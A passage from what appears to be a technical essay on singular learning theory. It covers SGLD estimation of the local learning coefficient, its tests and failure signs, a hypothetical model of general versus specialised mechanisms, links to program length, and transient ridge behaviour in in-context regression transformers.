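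The formula gives the smallest λ among all weight settings that compute the target function, and other settings can have a larger one. For example, if the first of two 10 × 10 matrices is invertible, then after any small change to it, exactly one choice of the second matrix still gives the target function. So 100 directions change the loss, and λ is 50 instead of the formula's 45.5.

Exact values also exist for some shallow nonlinear models, including certain networks with quadratic activations. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, reported that nobody had yet calculated λ for a deep nonlinear network.

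### The sampling estimator

The standard estimator is

λ̂ = nβ(E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

Here w* stands for the weights at which λ is measured, and E is an average over weights drawn from a modified posterior with density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The factor β, called the inverse temperature, weakens the influence of the data when it is below one. The γ term keeps the samples near w*.

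The estimator follows from the volume law. If we ignore sampling noise and the γ term, the amount of weight space with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Weighting this by exp(−nβt) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so nβ times the mean excess loss equals λ. A single draw of the excess loss, multiplied by nβ, has a standard deviation of √λ. With λ = 1,000, averaging a hundred independent draws would estimate λ with a standard error of about 3.

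Setting β = 1 fails because the training loss is noisy. Suppose a regular model has d weights, and w* is the minimum of the population loss. The training loss at w* is on average d/(2n) above its own minimum. Weights drawn at β = 1 also have an average training loss d/(2n) above that minimum, so the estimator averages zero instead of d/2. A smaller β spreads the samples out and raises their average loss to d/(2nβ) above the minimum, while the gap at w* stays the same. With β = 1/log n, the estimator averages (d/2)(1 − 1/log n), which approaches d/2 as n grows. It is still 7% too low on average at a million examples, although in this model the error disappears if w* is the minimum of the training loss instead.

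Watanabe proved that β = 1/log n also makes the estimator unbiased for singular models in the limit of large n. Lau and colleagues give the remaining random error as √(λ/(2 log n)) times a random factor. If that factor is about one, the error is about 6 when λ is 1,000 and n is a million. The error depends on the dataset, so running the sampler for longer doesn't reduce it. A smaller β would, but the samples would then lie further from w*, where the volume law may not hold. At β = 1/log n, the samples' typical excess loss is λ log n/n, or 0.014 nats in the same example.

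The localisation strength γ introduces a bias of its own. In a direction where the excess loss is ½hx² at distance x from w*, the contribution to λ̂ is

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

instead of ½. Directions with curvature h well below γ/(nβ) therefore hardly count. With a million examples, this threshold is 0.000014 for γ = 1 and 0.0014 for γ = 100. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the localised estimator recovers the true λ under suitable conditions on γ, but they have not established what those conditions are.

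### Running the sampler

Exact samplers need the gradient over the whole dataset at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses a small random batch, so a step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. The sampler starts at w*. Each step moves the weights a little way down the batch's loss gradient, multiplied by nβ, and a little way back towards w*, then adds random noise with variance ε, where ε is the step size. After a warm-up period, the user averages the batch losses, subtracts the loss at w* and multiplies by nβ.

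The step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler has not spread out fully by the end of the run and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push λ̂ up or make the weights overflow. Lau and colleagues recommend calculating how often an exact version of the algorithm would accept the proposed steps, and tuning ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower figure indicates numerical error and calls for a smaller step. (Their text says to increase the step in that case, which contradicts their own explanation and is probably a slip.)

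They advise running the chain until the loss stops rising and discarding everything before that point. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, λ̂ can be far too low. For their largest linear networks, they ran 50,000 steps and kept only the last 5,000.

In directions that don't affect the loss, the sampler stays close to w* because the run is short, and γ has almost no effect. With these settings (ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and γ = 1), the pull towards w* undoes only about 0.05% of a displacement over the whole run. A weight that doesn't affect the loss drifts by about 0.03, whereas its starting value is typically around 1. Hitchcock and Hoogland think that identifying what determines the region these chains explore is central to explaining why the chains work.

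No existing theorem guarantees that SGLD converges when it is used to estimate the learning coefficient. The existing proofs of convergence assume limits on how fast the gradient can grow, and Hitchcock and Hoogland show that linear networks with two or more layers violate these limits. The evidence for the estimator is therefore experimental.

### Tests against known values

Furman and Lau tested how using batches affects the estimate in a small ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. SGLD, which uses batches, gave nearly the same λ̂ as an exact full-gradient sampler at every sample size from 100 to 100,000. This rules out a large error from the batches, but an error in the estimator itself could affect both methods.

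Estimates of the learning coefficient λ can be checked on deep linear networks, where the true value is known. Lau and colleagues generated networks at six sizes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights, with 93 to 100 usable runs at each size up to 10 million and 54 at the largest. The estimates followed the theoretical values across the whole range, including when they first trained the network and estimated λ at the resulting weights. They published the relative errors in plots, but gave no summary percentage that could be used as an error bar elsewhere.

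Two features made this test easier than a real application. The labels contained no noise, so the test left out the errors in λ̂ that noisy labels cause. The researchers also compared each estimate with Aoyagi's minimum, which is only a lower bound for randomly chosen weights, so an estimate that matched it could still have been too low.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the second problem by constructing weights whose own λ is known. They tested five samplers on highly degenerate weights, where λ equals Aoyagi's minimum, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. They also tested more typical weights, but only in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because calculating the exact λ for such weights in larger networks requires too much computation.

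Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but a substantial share of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Versions that adapt the step size for each weight, as the training algorithms RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and in the larger models they more often ranked networks in the correct order.

The errors also depended on how degenerate the weights were. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical weights but underestimated λ at highly degenerate ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at typical weights, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Both patterns exaggerate the difference in λ between a more and a less degenerate solution. If they carry over to other networks, the calculated critical sample size will tend to be too large when the solution with the larger λ takes over.

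### Signs of a bad estimate

The true λ is always positive, so a negative estimate must be wrong. It means the sampler has found weights with a lower average loss than w*. This happens when training stopped before reaching a minimum or the chain drifted to a better solution. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, can also cause it, because the trained weights then minimise the loss plus the penalty instead of the loss alone.

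Errors in the loss matter most for highly degenerate solutions because their λ is small. At a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so an error of 0.0001 nats in the loss at w* changes λ̂ by 7. That is less than 1% of λ when λ is 1,000, but it can make the estimate negative when λ is 5. A smaller drift can lower the estimate without making it negative, so nothing looks wrong.

For negative estimates, Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps or a shorter chain, but the sampler may then explore too little. A larger γ also helps, but if it is too large, the samples reflect the pull towards w* more than the shape of the loss. For chains that drift or overflow, Lau and colleagues advise keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and lengthening the chain until the loss levels off again. Repeating the estimate with several values of γ and ε is sensible, because if λ̂ changes with them,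 it partly measures these settings.

The choice of sampler affects how easy it is to notice a failure. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the RMSProp version of SGLD fails obviously when the step size is too large, with overflows or estimates far above the theoretical maximum of half the number of weights. Plain SGLD can instead return a wrong estimate that looks plausible.

### Estimates in large models

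Lau and colleagues estimated λ at around 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights that classifies handwritten digits. The estimate varied little across 80 training runs, but all 80 estimates could share the same error.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, looked for an independent check in the openly available Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. A more degenerate model should tolerate coarser rounding, so they rounded the weights to a limited number of levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Their approximate argument is that a rounding cell must fit inside the low-loss region around w*, which requires about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, where d is the number of weights and ε is now the tolerated rise in loss.

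Over a large part of training, the required number of levels rose linearly with λ̂, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation. According to the argument, the logarithm of the number of levels, rather than the number itself, should be linear in λ, though the two relationships can be hard to tell apart over a narrow range.

This is good evidence that λ̂ tracks a real property of models of this size, but weaker evidence that its values are accurate. A straight-line fit would be just as good if every estimate were three times too high, and some correlation was likely anyway because both quantities rose during training. The fits also left out some checkpoints. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values. Such errors matter less for tracking one model than for the crossing equation, which needs differences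 in λ on the correct scale.

### From errors in λ to errors in the critical sample size

With equal constant terms, a small percentage error in Δλ produces a percentage error in the critical sample size that is log n/(log n − 1) times as large, or about 1.1 times for samples in the thousands to millions. A 10% error in Δλ therefore changes the critical sample size by about 11%. Δλ is hard to estimate accurately because it is usually a small difference between two large numbers.

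In the earlier addition example, the algorithm had a λ 40 higher than the table's and a loss 0.05 nats lower, which put the crossing at about 7,100 examples. Suppose the true values of λ are 1,040 and 1,000, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. The standard deviation of the difference is then √(104² + 100²), or about 144, so Δλ is 40 ± 144. At the upper end, 184, the crossing moves to about 39,000 examples. At the lower end, −104, there is no crossing and the algorithm leads from the start. If the errors are normally distributed, the measured difference has the wrong sign about 39% of the time.

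Errors shared by both estimates move the crossing far less. If both estimates are 10% too high, Δλ becomes 44 and the crossing moves to about 7,900. This is a good reason to use the same sampler and settings for both solutions, as Lau and colleagues do when they compare training methods. But doing so doesn't remove a bias that depends on degeneracy. If the estimate of λ is 5% too low for the table and accurate for the algorithm, Δλ becomes 90 and the crossing moves to about 17,600.

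Determining Δλ to within 10% from independent estimates would require each λ to be accurate to about 0.3%, or 3 units. About 130 independent draws would reduce the sampler's random error to that level, but the random error from the dataset can be twice as large even with a million examples. Using the same data for both solutions may cancel part of the dataset error. No published test on a nonlinear network establishes accuracy close to this level.

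### One number for a whole network

The estimate λ̂ describes all the weights of a trained network together, so for a network that adds numbers, it also includes the contributions of reading the input and formatting the output. To find the addition mechanism's contribution, one has to compare the network with another of the same architecture that lacks the mechanism but is otherwise as similar as possible.

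The 6-gon represents one more feature than the 5-gon and its λ is 1.5 higher, but the other five arrows have also moved, so the 1.5 is the net effect of changing the whole arrangement. The crossing equation requires exactly this net difference, but adding a sixth feature in a different network may change λ by a different amount.

One can also sample only some of the weights and hold the rest fixed. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this for individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, in a small four-layer model. The resulting estimates don't generally add up to the λ of the whole network. If the excess loss is (a + b)², each weight has λ = 1/2 when the other is fixed at zero, but the pair together also has λ = 1/2, so adding the two counts the same constraint twice. If the excess loss is a²b², it doesn't depend on either weight while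 the other is fixed at zero, so each has λ = 0, yet the pair has λ = 1/2. A mechanism may also use several heads, and a head may serve several mechanisms. Comparing whole networks avoids these problems, but it means subtracting one large estimate from another, each with its own error.

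## Comparing the cost of one general mechanism with many specialised ones

When the parts of a network share no weights and contribute separately to the loss, the network's learning coefficient is the sum of the parts' coefficients. A table of independently stored answers nearly meets these conditions, so we can estimate how its learning coefficient grows with the number of entries and compare it with the fixed coefficient of a general mechanism.

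### When learning coefficients add

Suppose that the weights fall into two groups, u and v, that the excess loss has the form K(u, v) = f(u) + g(v), and that the prior treats the two groups as independent. The integral behind the free energy then splits into two factors:

∫∫ exp(−nf(u) − ng(v)) φ₁(u) φ₂(v) du dv = ∫ exp(−nf(u)) φ₁(u) du × ∫ exp(−ng(v)) φ₂(v) dv

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the penalties λ₁ log n and λ₂ log n add, and λ = λ₁ + λ₂. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves this rule and shows that the multiplicities combine to m₁ + m₂ − 1. For the excess loss a² + b⁴, the rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

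The rule can hold without complete separation. Lin also shows that two excess losses have the same λ if each stays within a constant factor of the other. The loss a² + ab + b² mixes its two weights, but it always lies between one half and three halves of a² + b², so its λ is still 1. The rule fails for (a + b)², which is zero along a whole line and so does not stay within a constant factor of a² + b². Interaction makes little difference for the polygons in the toy model of superposition. Each represented feature has three weights of its own, which suggests λ = 9 for the 6-gon and 7.5 for the 5-gon. The true values are each 0.5 lower, because the whole polygon can rotate freely.

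*Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008) gives the corresponding rule in algebraic geometry for complex functions, where the sum never exceeds 1. The λ of a network has no such upper limit, because excess losses are never negative and so can't cancel each other as complex terms can.

By this rule, k specialised mechanisms, each with a learning coefficient of λ_h, have a total coefficient of kλ_h. A general mechanism has a single coefficient, λ_g, however many cases it handles. If both solutions fit the data perfectly, the general mechanism has the lower free energy at large n when λ_g < kλ_h. But a network can also store answers to only the common questions and get some of the rare ones wrong. This partial table often has a lower learning coefficient than a complete one.

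### A hypothetical task with common and rare cases

The following example is invented to show how these costs interact. It is not a published model or experiment.

A task has infinitely many cases, and case i makes up a fraction p_i = i^(−α)/ζ(α) of the examples, where α > 1. Dividing by ζ(α), the sum of i^(−α) over all i, makes the fractions add up to one. With α = 2, ζ(α) is about 1.645, so the most common case makes up 61% of examples, the tenth 0.6% and the hundredth 0.006%.

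A case the network does not handle adds ℓ nats of excess loss each time it occurs. A specialised mechanism removes this loss for one case and adds λ_h to the learning coefficient. The general mechanism removes the loss for all cases and has a coefficient of λ_g. We assume for now that the mechanisms use separate weights, that the general mechanism is exact, and that constant terms are negligible.

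A mechanism for case i lowers the free energy once the loss it prevents exceeds its penalty:

n p_i ℓ > λ_h log n

Common cases pass this test first. Let k be the number that have passed it at sample size n. At the borderline, nℓk^(−α)/ζ(α) = λ_h log n, so

k = (nℓ / (ζ(α) λ_h log n))^(1/α)

The specialised solution has a penalty of kλ_h log n for its mechanisms, and it also incurs loss on the cases it leaves out. The total frequency of those cases is about k^(1−α)/((α − 1)ζ(α)). Multiplying this by nℓ and using the borderline condition gives a loss of kλ_h log n/(α − 1). The two parts add up to

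kλ_h log n × α/(α − 1)

The general mechanism has a penalty of λ_g log n and no excess loss. It therefore has the lower free energy when

k > (λ_g/λ_h) × (α − 1)/α

With α = 2, λ_g = 100, λ_h = 1 and ℓ = 1, the general mechanism takes over once about 50 cases are worth handling separately, although its λ equals that of 100 specialised mechanisms combined. At that point, the cases the specialised solution leaves out add as much to its free energy as the mechanisms it has. The table gives the free energies in nats, excluding the loss that both solutions share.

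| Sample size | Cases handled separately | Penalty for their mechanisms | Loss on the other cases | Specialised total | General total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 | 62 | 64 | 126 | 691 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 230 | 238 | 469 | 921 |
| 44,000 | 50 | 535 | 530 | 1,064 | 1,069 |
| 100,000 | 72 | 829 | 839 | 1,667 | 1,151 |

The general mechanism overtakes the specialised ones at about 44,000 examples. By then the 50 specialised mechanisms handle 98.8% of the examples, so switching lowers the average loss by only 0.012 nats. The improvement comes from the remaining 1.2%, which the specialised mechanisms get wrong and the general mechanism gets right. The transition would therefore be hard to see in a plot of average loss but clear in a test on rare cases.

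The same result follows from plotting loss against λ. Solutions with increasing numbers of specialised mechanisms form a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. The general mechanism is a point at λ = 100 and zero excess loss. The lower convex hull of all these points follows the curve to about 50 mechanisms, then runs in a straight line to the general one. A solution with 70 specialised mechanisms lies above this line, so it never has the lowest free energy, even though its λ is smaller than the general mechanism's.

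For other values, the critical sample size follows from

n / log n = ζ(α) (λ_h/ℓ) k^α

with k at its crossing value. Doubling λ_g to 200 doubles the number of cases to 100 and raises the sample size to about 200,000. The distribution of cases matters even more. With α = 1.5, rare cases are more common, and the crossing comes at about 33 cases and 4,200 examples. With α = 3, it comes at about 67 cases and 5.5 million examples. Halving ℓ leaves the number of cases at 50 but raises the sample size to about 94,000, because each case must occur more often before it is worth a mechanism.

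### Equally frequent cases

Now suppose the task has M cases, each with frequency 1/M, and that λ_g = 100, λ_h = 1 and ℓ = 1 as before. All the specialised mechanisms become worthwhile at the same sample size, so the best specialised solution is either an empty table or a complete one. A complete table has λ = Mλ_h and, like the general mechanism, no excess loss.

If Mλ_h is below λ_g, the general mechanism never leads. With 80 cases, for example, the empty table leads up to about 500 examples and the complete table leads after that. The complete table's advantage over the general mechanism is 20 log n, which reaches 276 nats at a million examples and keeps growing with more.

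With 120 cases, the general mechanism replaces the empty table at about 650 examples, or between five and six per case, before the complete table becomes worthwhile.

The number of samples and the number of distinct cases are therefore separate scales. They seem to be one scale in the power-law example because the list of cases never ends, so a larger sample always makes more cases worth handling. If the same power law with α = 2 stops after 120 cases, the general mechanism overtakes the specialised ones at about 95,000 examples instead of 44,000, when 71 cases have their own mechanisms. If it stops after 80 cases, the general mechanism never overtakes them.

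An experiment that enlarges a dataset and finds a general solution may have increased the number of examples, n, or the number of kinds of problem, M. New examples of the same 80 problems increase n but not M, while new kinds of problem increase M. Training for longer on the same examples changes neither. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to vary M while holding n fixed. Some experiments on transformers have varied M directly and found thresholds in M.

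### Mechanisms that share weights

Real specialised mechanisms share some work, such as reading the input and writing the output, and this delays the point at which the general mechanism overtakes them. If sharing halves the complexity that each further mechanism adds, so that λ_h is 0.5, that point in the power-law example moves from 50 cases and 44,000 examples to 100 cases and about 94,000 examples.

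A table also needs a way to recognise which case applies, and this instead favours the general mechanism. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2026) analyse a version of this arrangement in Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a fixed list of rules. Their machine first classifies its input and then uses one of two separate sets of rules. An error in one set cannot affect inputs that use the other, so the entries of the Hessian that link the two sets are zero. The classifying rules still interact with both sets, so the separation is only partial. If a classifier adds 20 to the λ of any specialised solution and the general mechanism does not need one, the crossing comes earlier, at 40 cases and about 27,000 examples. If the classifier's addition to λ grows with the number of cases, it acts like a larger λ_h and also favours the general mechanism.

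Weights that no mechanism uses can also add to λ. Suppose an idle unit contributes the product of two weights, ab, to an output where it should contribute nothing. Its excess loss is proportional to a²b², so its λ is 1/2, not zero. λ_h and λ_g should then measure only the increase in λ from putting idle weights to use. If this halves both values, the crossing is still at 50 cases, but the sample size falls to about 20,000.

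### A general mechanism that is not exact

Suppose that the general mechanism has an excess loss of δ nats on every example. Its free energy then contains a term nδ, which eventually outgrows the specialised total, since with α = 2 that total grows only as √(n log n). The general mechanism can lead for a limited range of sample sizes, or not at all. In the power-law example it leads somewhere only if

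δ < ℓλ_h / (ζ(2) λ_g)

which is about 0.006 nats. With δ = 0.003, it leads from about 62,000 examples to about 2.9 million, where a solution with roughly 350 specialised mechanisms overtakes it.

This return to specialised mechanisms depends on the network having to choose between the general mechanism and the specialised ones. A network may also be able to combine a general rule with stored corrections, as English speakers do when they add "-ed" to most verbs and memorise the irregular ones. If each correction adds λ_h to the solution's complexity and removes the remaining loss for one case, the combination overtakes the purely specialised solution at about 50,000 examples and stays ahead. An error in the general mechanism therefore delays its takeover with or without corrections, but makes the takeover temporary only if the network cannot correct individual cases with little added complexity.

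### Constant terms and rare cases

The assumption about constant terms is the weakest of the three. A mechanism for case i learns only from examples of that case. Its contribution to the excess loss is p_i times the loss on the case, so the volume law gives it a penalty of

λ_h log(n p_i) + c_h

where c_h is its own constant term. The simpler calculation used λ_h log n. The difference, λ_h log p_i, does not grow with n for a fixed case and so belongs to the constant term. But the borderline case becomes rarer as n grows, and at the crossing it has occurred only about 11 times. The logarithm of 11 is 2.4, while the logarithm of 44,000 is 10.7.

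The calculation therefore overestimates the penalty for rare cases, and the correction depends on c_h. If c_h is 2 nats and the general mechanism has no constant term, the general mechanism takes over at about 140 cases and 100,000 examples. If c_h is 10 nats, it takes over at about 38 cases and 30,000 examples. A c_h of about 6.4 nats gives the original crossing at 44,000 examples. General mechanisms also have constant terms, however. With c_h at 2 nats, a constant term of 200 nats for the general mechanism, in the same proportion to its λ, moves the crossing from 100,000 to about 145,000 examples. Watanabe's formula is in any case unreliable for a mechanism with only about ten relevant examples.

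Murfet and Troiani expect lower-order terms to matter in the learning of programs, and describe the learning coefficient as a starting point for the theory. Dmitry Vaintrob raises a more basic objection in short posts on LessWrong. He describes a theory of wide networks in which each neuron draws its weights at random from a common distribution, and the outputs are approximately right because the individual errors average out. The free energy then depends, to first order, on the number of neurons rather than on the basin around a single singular point. If a general solution and a specialised one both take this form, values of λ measured at single points could overstate or understate their costs.

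### Program length and the learning coefficient

For most algorithms, nobody knows λ_g. The length of a computer program for the algorithm would be a convenient substitute. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Several papers connect this complexity with λ, but none of them proves that the solution with the shorter program has the smaller λ.

Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge (2021), in *Geometry of Program Synthesis*, embed Turing machines in a continuous space where λ is defined. An ordinary machine has one rule for each combination of tape symbol and internal state. The rule specifies what to write, which state to enter and which way to move. Clift and colleagues replace each of these instructions with a probability distribution over possible instructions, so ordinary machines become special points in a space of noisy ones. They relate the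 λ of a learning problem in this space to Kolmogorov complexity.

Counting parameters shows why a machine that uses few of its rules on the data has a small λ. With s symbols and q states, each rule has s + q continuous parameters. If the machine uses only r rules on the data, the parameters of the other rules can vary freely while those r rules stay intact. Each parameter of the r rules adds at most 1/2 to λ, so λ is at most r(s + q)/2. A machine with many active rules can also have a small λ if errors in those rules do little harm.

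To study how harmful such errors are, Murfet and Troiani run a machine while allowing misreadings of its rules, and count the patterns of misreading that change its output. These counts determine the derivatives of a polynomial with the same λ as the excess loss. The Hessian entry for two parameters is proportional to the average, over inputs, of the product of their error counts. A parameter that matters only for a rare case has a correspondingly small curvature, which is another reason why rare cases take little information to store.

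The main example is a machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. It has three symbols and two states, which makes six rules and 30 parameters. The test runs it for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the parameters, no single misreading changes any output. Two combinations of the other six parameters also have no curvature, which leaves four curved directions, so λ is at least 2.

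Error correction also gives an upper bound. If a machine gives the right output despite any C misreadings among a chosen set of D parameters, and the other parameters are fixed, then

λ ≤ D / (2(C + 1))

The example machine tolerates one misreading among its 24 harmless parameters, so λ is at most 24/4 = 6 for those parameters alone. The other six add at most 1/2 each, so λ is at most 9 for the whole machine, compared with 15 if we simply took half the parameter count.

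This bound can be lower for a more robust program, even if that program is longer. For example, adding an error-correcting routine lengthens a program but can lower the bound on λ for the parameters it protects. Whether λ falls for the whole machine depends on what can go wrong in the added routine, which Murfet and Troiani leave open. They show that two machines with identical outputs can have different local geometry. At large n, the posterior favours the machine with the smaller λ, which need not have the shorter program.

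Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, prove a theorem that contains both λ and program length. The Solomonoff distribution gives a string of data the probability that a universal computer produces it when its input is random bits. Data with a short program are likely under this distribution, because a program of B bits appears at the start of a random input with probability 2^(−B). Minus the logarithm of the probability is a code length for the data. Troiani and Murfet prove that, for n independent examples,

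code length ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

The right-hand side has the same form as Watanabe's formula for the free energy. The proof constructs one program that imitates a Bayesian model. The program uses random bits to choose a cell in weight space, with probability equal to the cell's share of the prior. It then generates examples from the weights at the centre of the cell, dividing the cell into smaller ones as it goes. By the t-th example, the cells are small enough that the error in its log-probability is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, or 1.64 nats, so one fixed program reproduces the Bayesian probability of the data to within a factor of about 5.2 at every sample size. The theorem requires the conditions of Watanabe's theorem. The model must also be one that a computer can evaluate to any precision, and it must give every output at least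 some fixed positive probability.

The program length in this result is part of the bounded term. The program describes the architecture, the prior and the sampling procedure, so its length is the same for every solution the network could learn. The code length needed to specify a particular solution appears in the λ log n term. The theorem therefore does not compare the program for addition with the program for a table.

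The inequality also holds in only one direction. If some program of B bits computes the predictions of the best weights, the Solomonoff code length is at most nLₙ(w₀) plus about B log 2, with no term in log n. For λ = 100 and 44,000 examples, λ log n is 1,069 nats, or about 1,540 bits. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the Solomonoff code is already shorter than the bound, and the gap widens as n grows. So a network can have a large λ for a function with a short program.

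*From SLT to AIT*, a post by Lucius Bushnaq of the AI company Goodfire, uses volume in weight space to prove a bound on a Bayesian learner's prediction error. For any reference setting of the weights, the bound depends on the share of the prior volume occupied by settings whose log-probabilities differ from the reference by at most ε on every possible input. If C is minus the base-2 logarithm of this share, the learner's total expected prediction error over n examples, in bits, is at most the reference network's total error plus nε + C. The proof keeps only the part of the Bayesian average that comes from these settings. It requires neither a large sample nor independent examples, so the bound still holds if the inputs change after training.

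C resembles λ log(1/ε), but it counts only weights that agree with the reference on every input. The learning coefficient uses the average loss on the training distribution, so weights that fail on a case absent from training still count towards the volume. This difference matters when comparing a table with an algorithm, because the two differ most on unseen cases. The post leaves open whether C follows a law of the form λ log(1/ε).

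Among programs of a fixed length, computations that need fewer bits occupy more volume. If a program needs only 100 bits of a 1,000-bit string, the other 900 can take any values, so at least a fraction 2^(−100) of all such strings perform the same computation. The Goodfire post presents two conjectures about whether neural networks have the same property. One is that a computer with enough time and memory can predict as well as a Bayesian network, apart from a penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since computers can simulate networks.

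Comparing λ_g with kλ_h requires the reverse conjecture, that every short program occupies a correspondingly large volume of a network's weight space. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. He tried and failed to prove it for transformers that write out intermediate steps, which can simulate a general-purpose computer. The obstacle is that unused weights are still constrained. A strongly negative bias can switch off an idle ReLU unit and leave its other weights fairly free, but the bias must stay negative and the other weights must stay too small to overcome it. Each idle unit therefore reduces the volume available to the solution, whereas a program's spare bits do not.

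## General solutions that are cheaper but less accurate in transformers trained on regression

The general mechanism in the power-law example was exact but had a large learning coefficient. In some experiments on small transformers, the general solution is instead simpler but fits the training distribution less well. The crossing equation then implies that the general solution leads at small sample sizes and a specialised one replaces it at larger ones.

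### A fixed list of linear rules

In these experiments, a transformer reads a sequence of 16 input-output pairs. Each input is a list of eight random numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. The eight weights stay the same throughout the sequence. The transformer has to predict each output from its input and the earlier pairs. It is never given the weights, so it has to infer them from the sequence, which is called in-context learning.

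Before training, the experimenters draw M rules at random and keep them fixed. Each training sequence uses one of these rules, chosen with equal probability. M is the task diversity, and each sequence counts as one example towards n.

This design comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), which compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The specialised predictor averages the M rules on the training list, weighting each in proportion to exp(−E/(2σ²)), where E is the rule's total squared error on the pairs so far and σ² is the noise variance. No other predictor has a lower expected squared error on the training distribution. The general predictor is ridge regression, which fits the coefficients by least squares with a small penalty on their size. It does not use the list and would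 be the best choice if every sequence had a new random rule.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers, the known rules are the slopes 0.5 and 2, and σ² is 0.125. The first pair is x = 1, y = 1.8. The specialised predictor puts almost all its weight on the steeper rule and estimates a slope of 1.998. Ridge regression estimates 1.8/(1 + 0.125) = 1.6, because its penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. If the true slope is 2, the specialised predictor is much closer. Now suppose the true slope is 1.2, which is not one of the known rules, and ten pairs all have x = 1 and y = 1.2. Ridge regression estimates 1.19, while the specialised predictor estimates 0.50, the nearer of its two slopes.

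Ridge regression needs at least eight pairs to determine a rule with eight coefficients, while the specialised predictor only has to pick one from a list. At a noise variance of 0.125, a single pair typically rules out more than four fifths of the wrong rules, so about three pairs are enough for a list of 128 rules and about six for a list of 32,768. The specialised predictor's advantage shrinks slowly as the list grows, roughly with the logarithm of the number of rules, M. By a rough calculation, its squared error, averaged over the 16 predictions, is lower than ridge regression's by 1.4 with 32 rules and by 1.1 with 128.

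When trained on up to about 64 rules, Raventós and colleagues' transformers made nearly the same predictions as the specialised predictor. Their smaller transformers, when trained on more than about 2,900 rules, had learning curves like that of a network trained on an unlimited supply of rules. The curves were similar whether training lasted 500,000 steps or 2 million. The number of rules at which this change occurs is called the task-diversity threshold. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* finds a similar transition with a measure of diversity other than the number of rules.

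Raventós and colleagues call the networks above the threshold non-Bayesian, because a Bayesian who knew the list of training tasks would not use ridge regression. That claim is about inference within a sequence, and it doesn't settle whether the posterior over the network's weights, given n sequences, would favour weights that implement ridge regression.

### Networks that approach ridge regression and then leave it

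Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed study of how these solutions replace each other during training, in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768, and once with a new rule for every sequence. Each run took 150,000 steps with 1,024 new sequences per step, or 153.6 million sequences in total. Every run started from the same weights, and each larger list of rules contained the smaller ones, so one rule was common to all the networks.

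With up to 128 rules, the fully trained networks behaved approximately like the specialised predictor. With 362 or more, they behaved like ridge regression. The networks with 182 and 256 rules ended in between, and their loss was still falling very slowly.

For networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, the loss on sequences with new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had already observed this effect, which Carroll and colleagues call transient ridge. The table gives the training step at which the loss on new rules was lowest.

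| Number of rules | Step with the lowest loss on new rules | Sequences seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | 2.6 million |
| 32 | 3,180 | 3.3 million |
| 46 | 3,300 | 3.4 million |
| 64 | 9,200 | 9.4 million |
| 128 | 14,700 | 15.1 million |
| 256 | 29,700 | 30.4 million |

More rules thus delay specialisation, but the size of the delay is hard to interpret. The step at which the minimum occurs hardly changes from 16 to 46 rules, then nearly triples from 46 to 64. All of these minima also fall within the warm-up, the first 50,000 steps, when the learning rate was rising steadily. From 16 to 128 rules, the number of rules M grows by a factor of 8, the number of steps by 5.7, and the sum of the learning rates over those steps by about 33. The delay therefore grows more slowly than M if measured in steps, but faster if measured by the summed learning rate.

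Good performance on new rules doesn't by itself show that a network was imitating ridge regression on its training rules, so Carroll and colleagues recorded each network's predictions on 512 sequences that used the common rule. They treated the 8,192 predictions at each checkpoint as one point, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points varied most. One of the two main directions matched the difference between ridge regression and the specialised predictor. Networks trained on few rules went straight to the specialised predictor, while those trained on an intermediate number detoured towards ridge regression. The third to fifth predictions in a sequence contributed most to this direction, as expected if the specialised predictor recognises the rule after a few pairs.

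The two main directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce curved paths even from random motion. Carroll and colleagues rely on the detour only because its turning points coincide with those in the loss on new rules.

### The crossing equation at different numbers of rules

Let A be the solution close to ridge regression and B the specialised solution. B has a lower loss than A at every finite M. Carroll and colleagues assume that the constant terms cancel and distinguish three ranges of M.

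With few rules, B has a much lower loss and probably also a smaller λ, because a short list takes little information to store. B then has the higher posterior probability at every sample size, and a network that followed the posterior would learn B directly.

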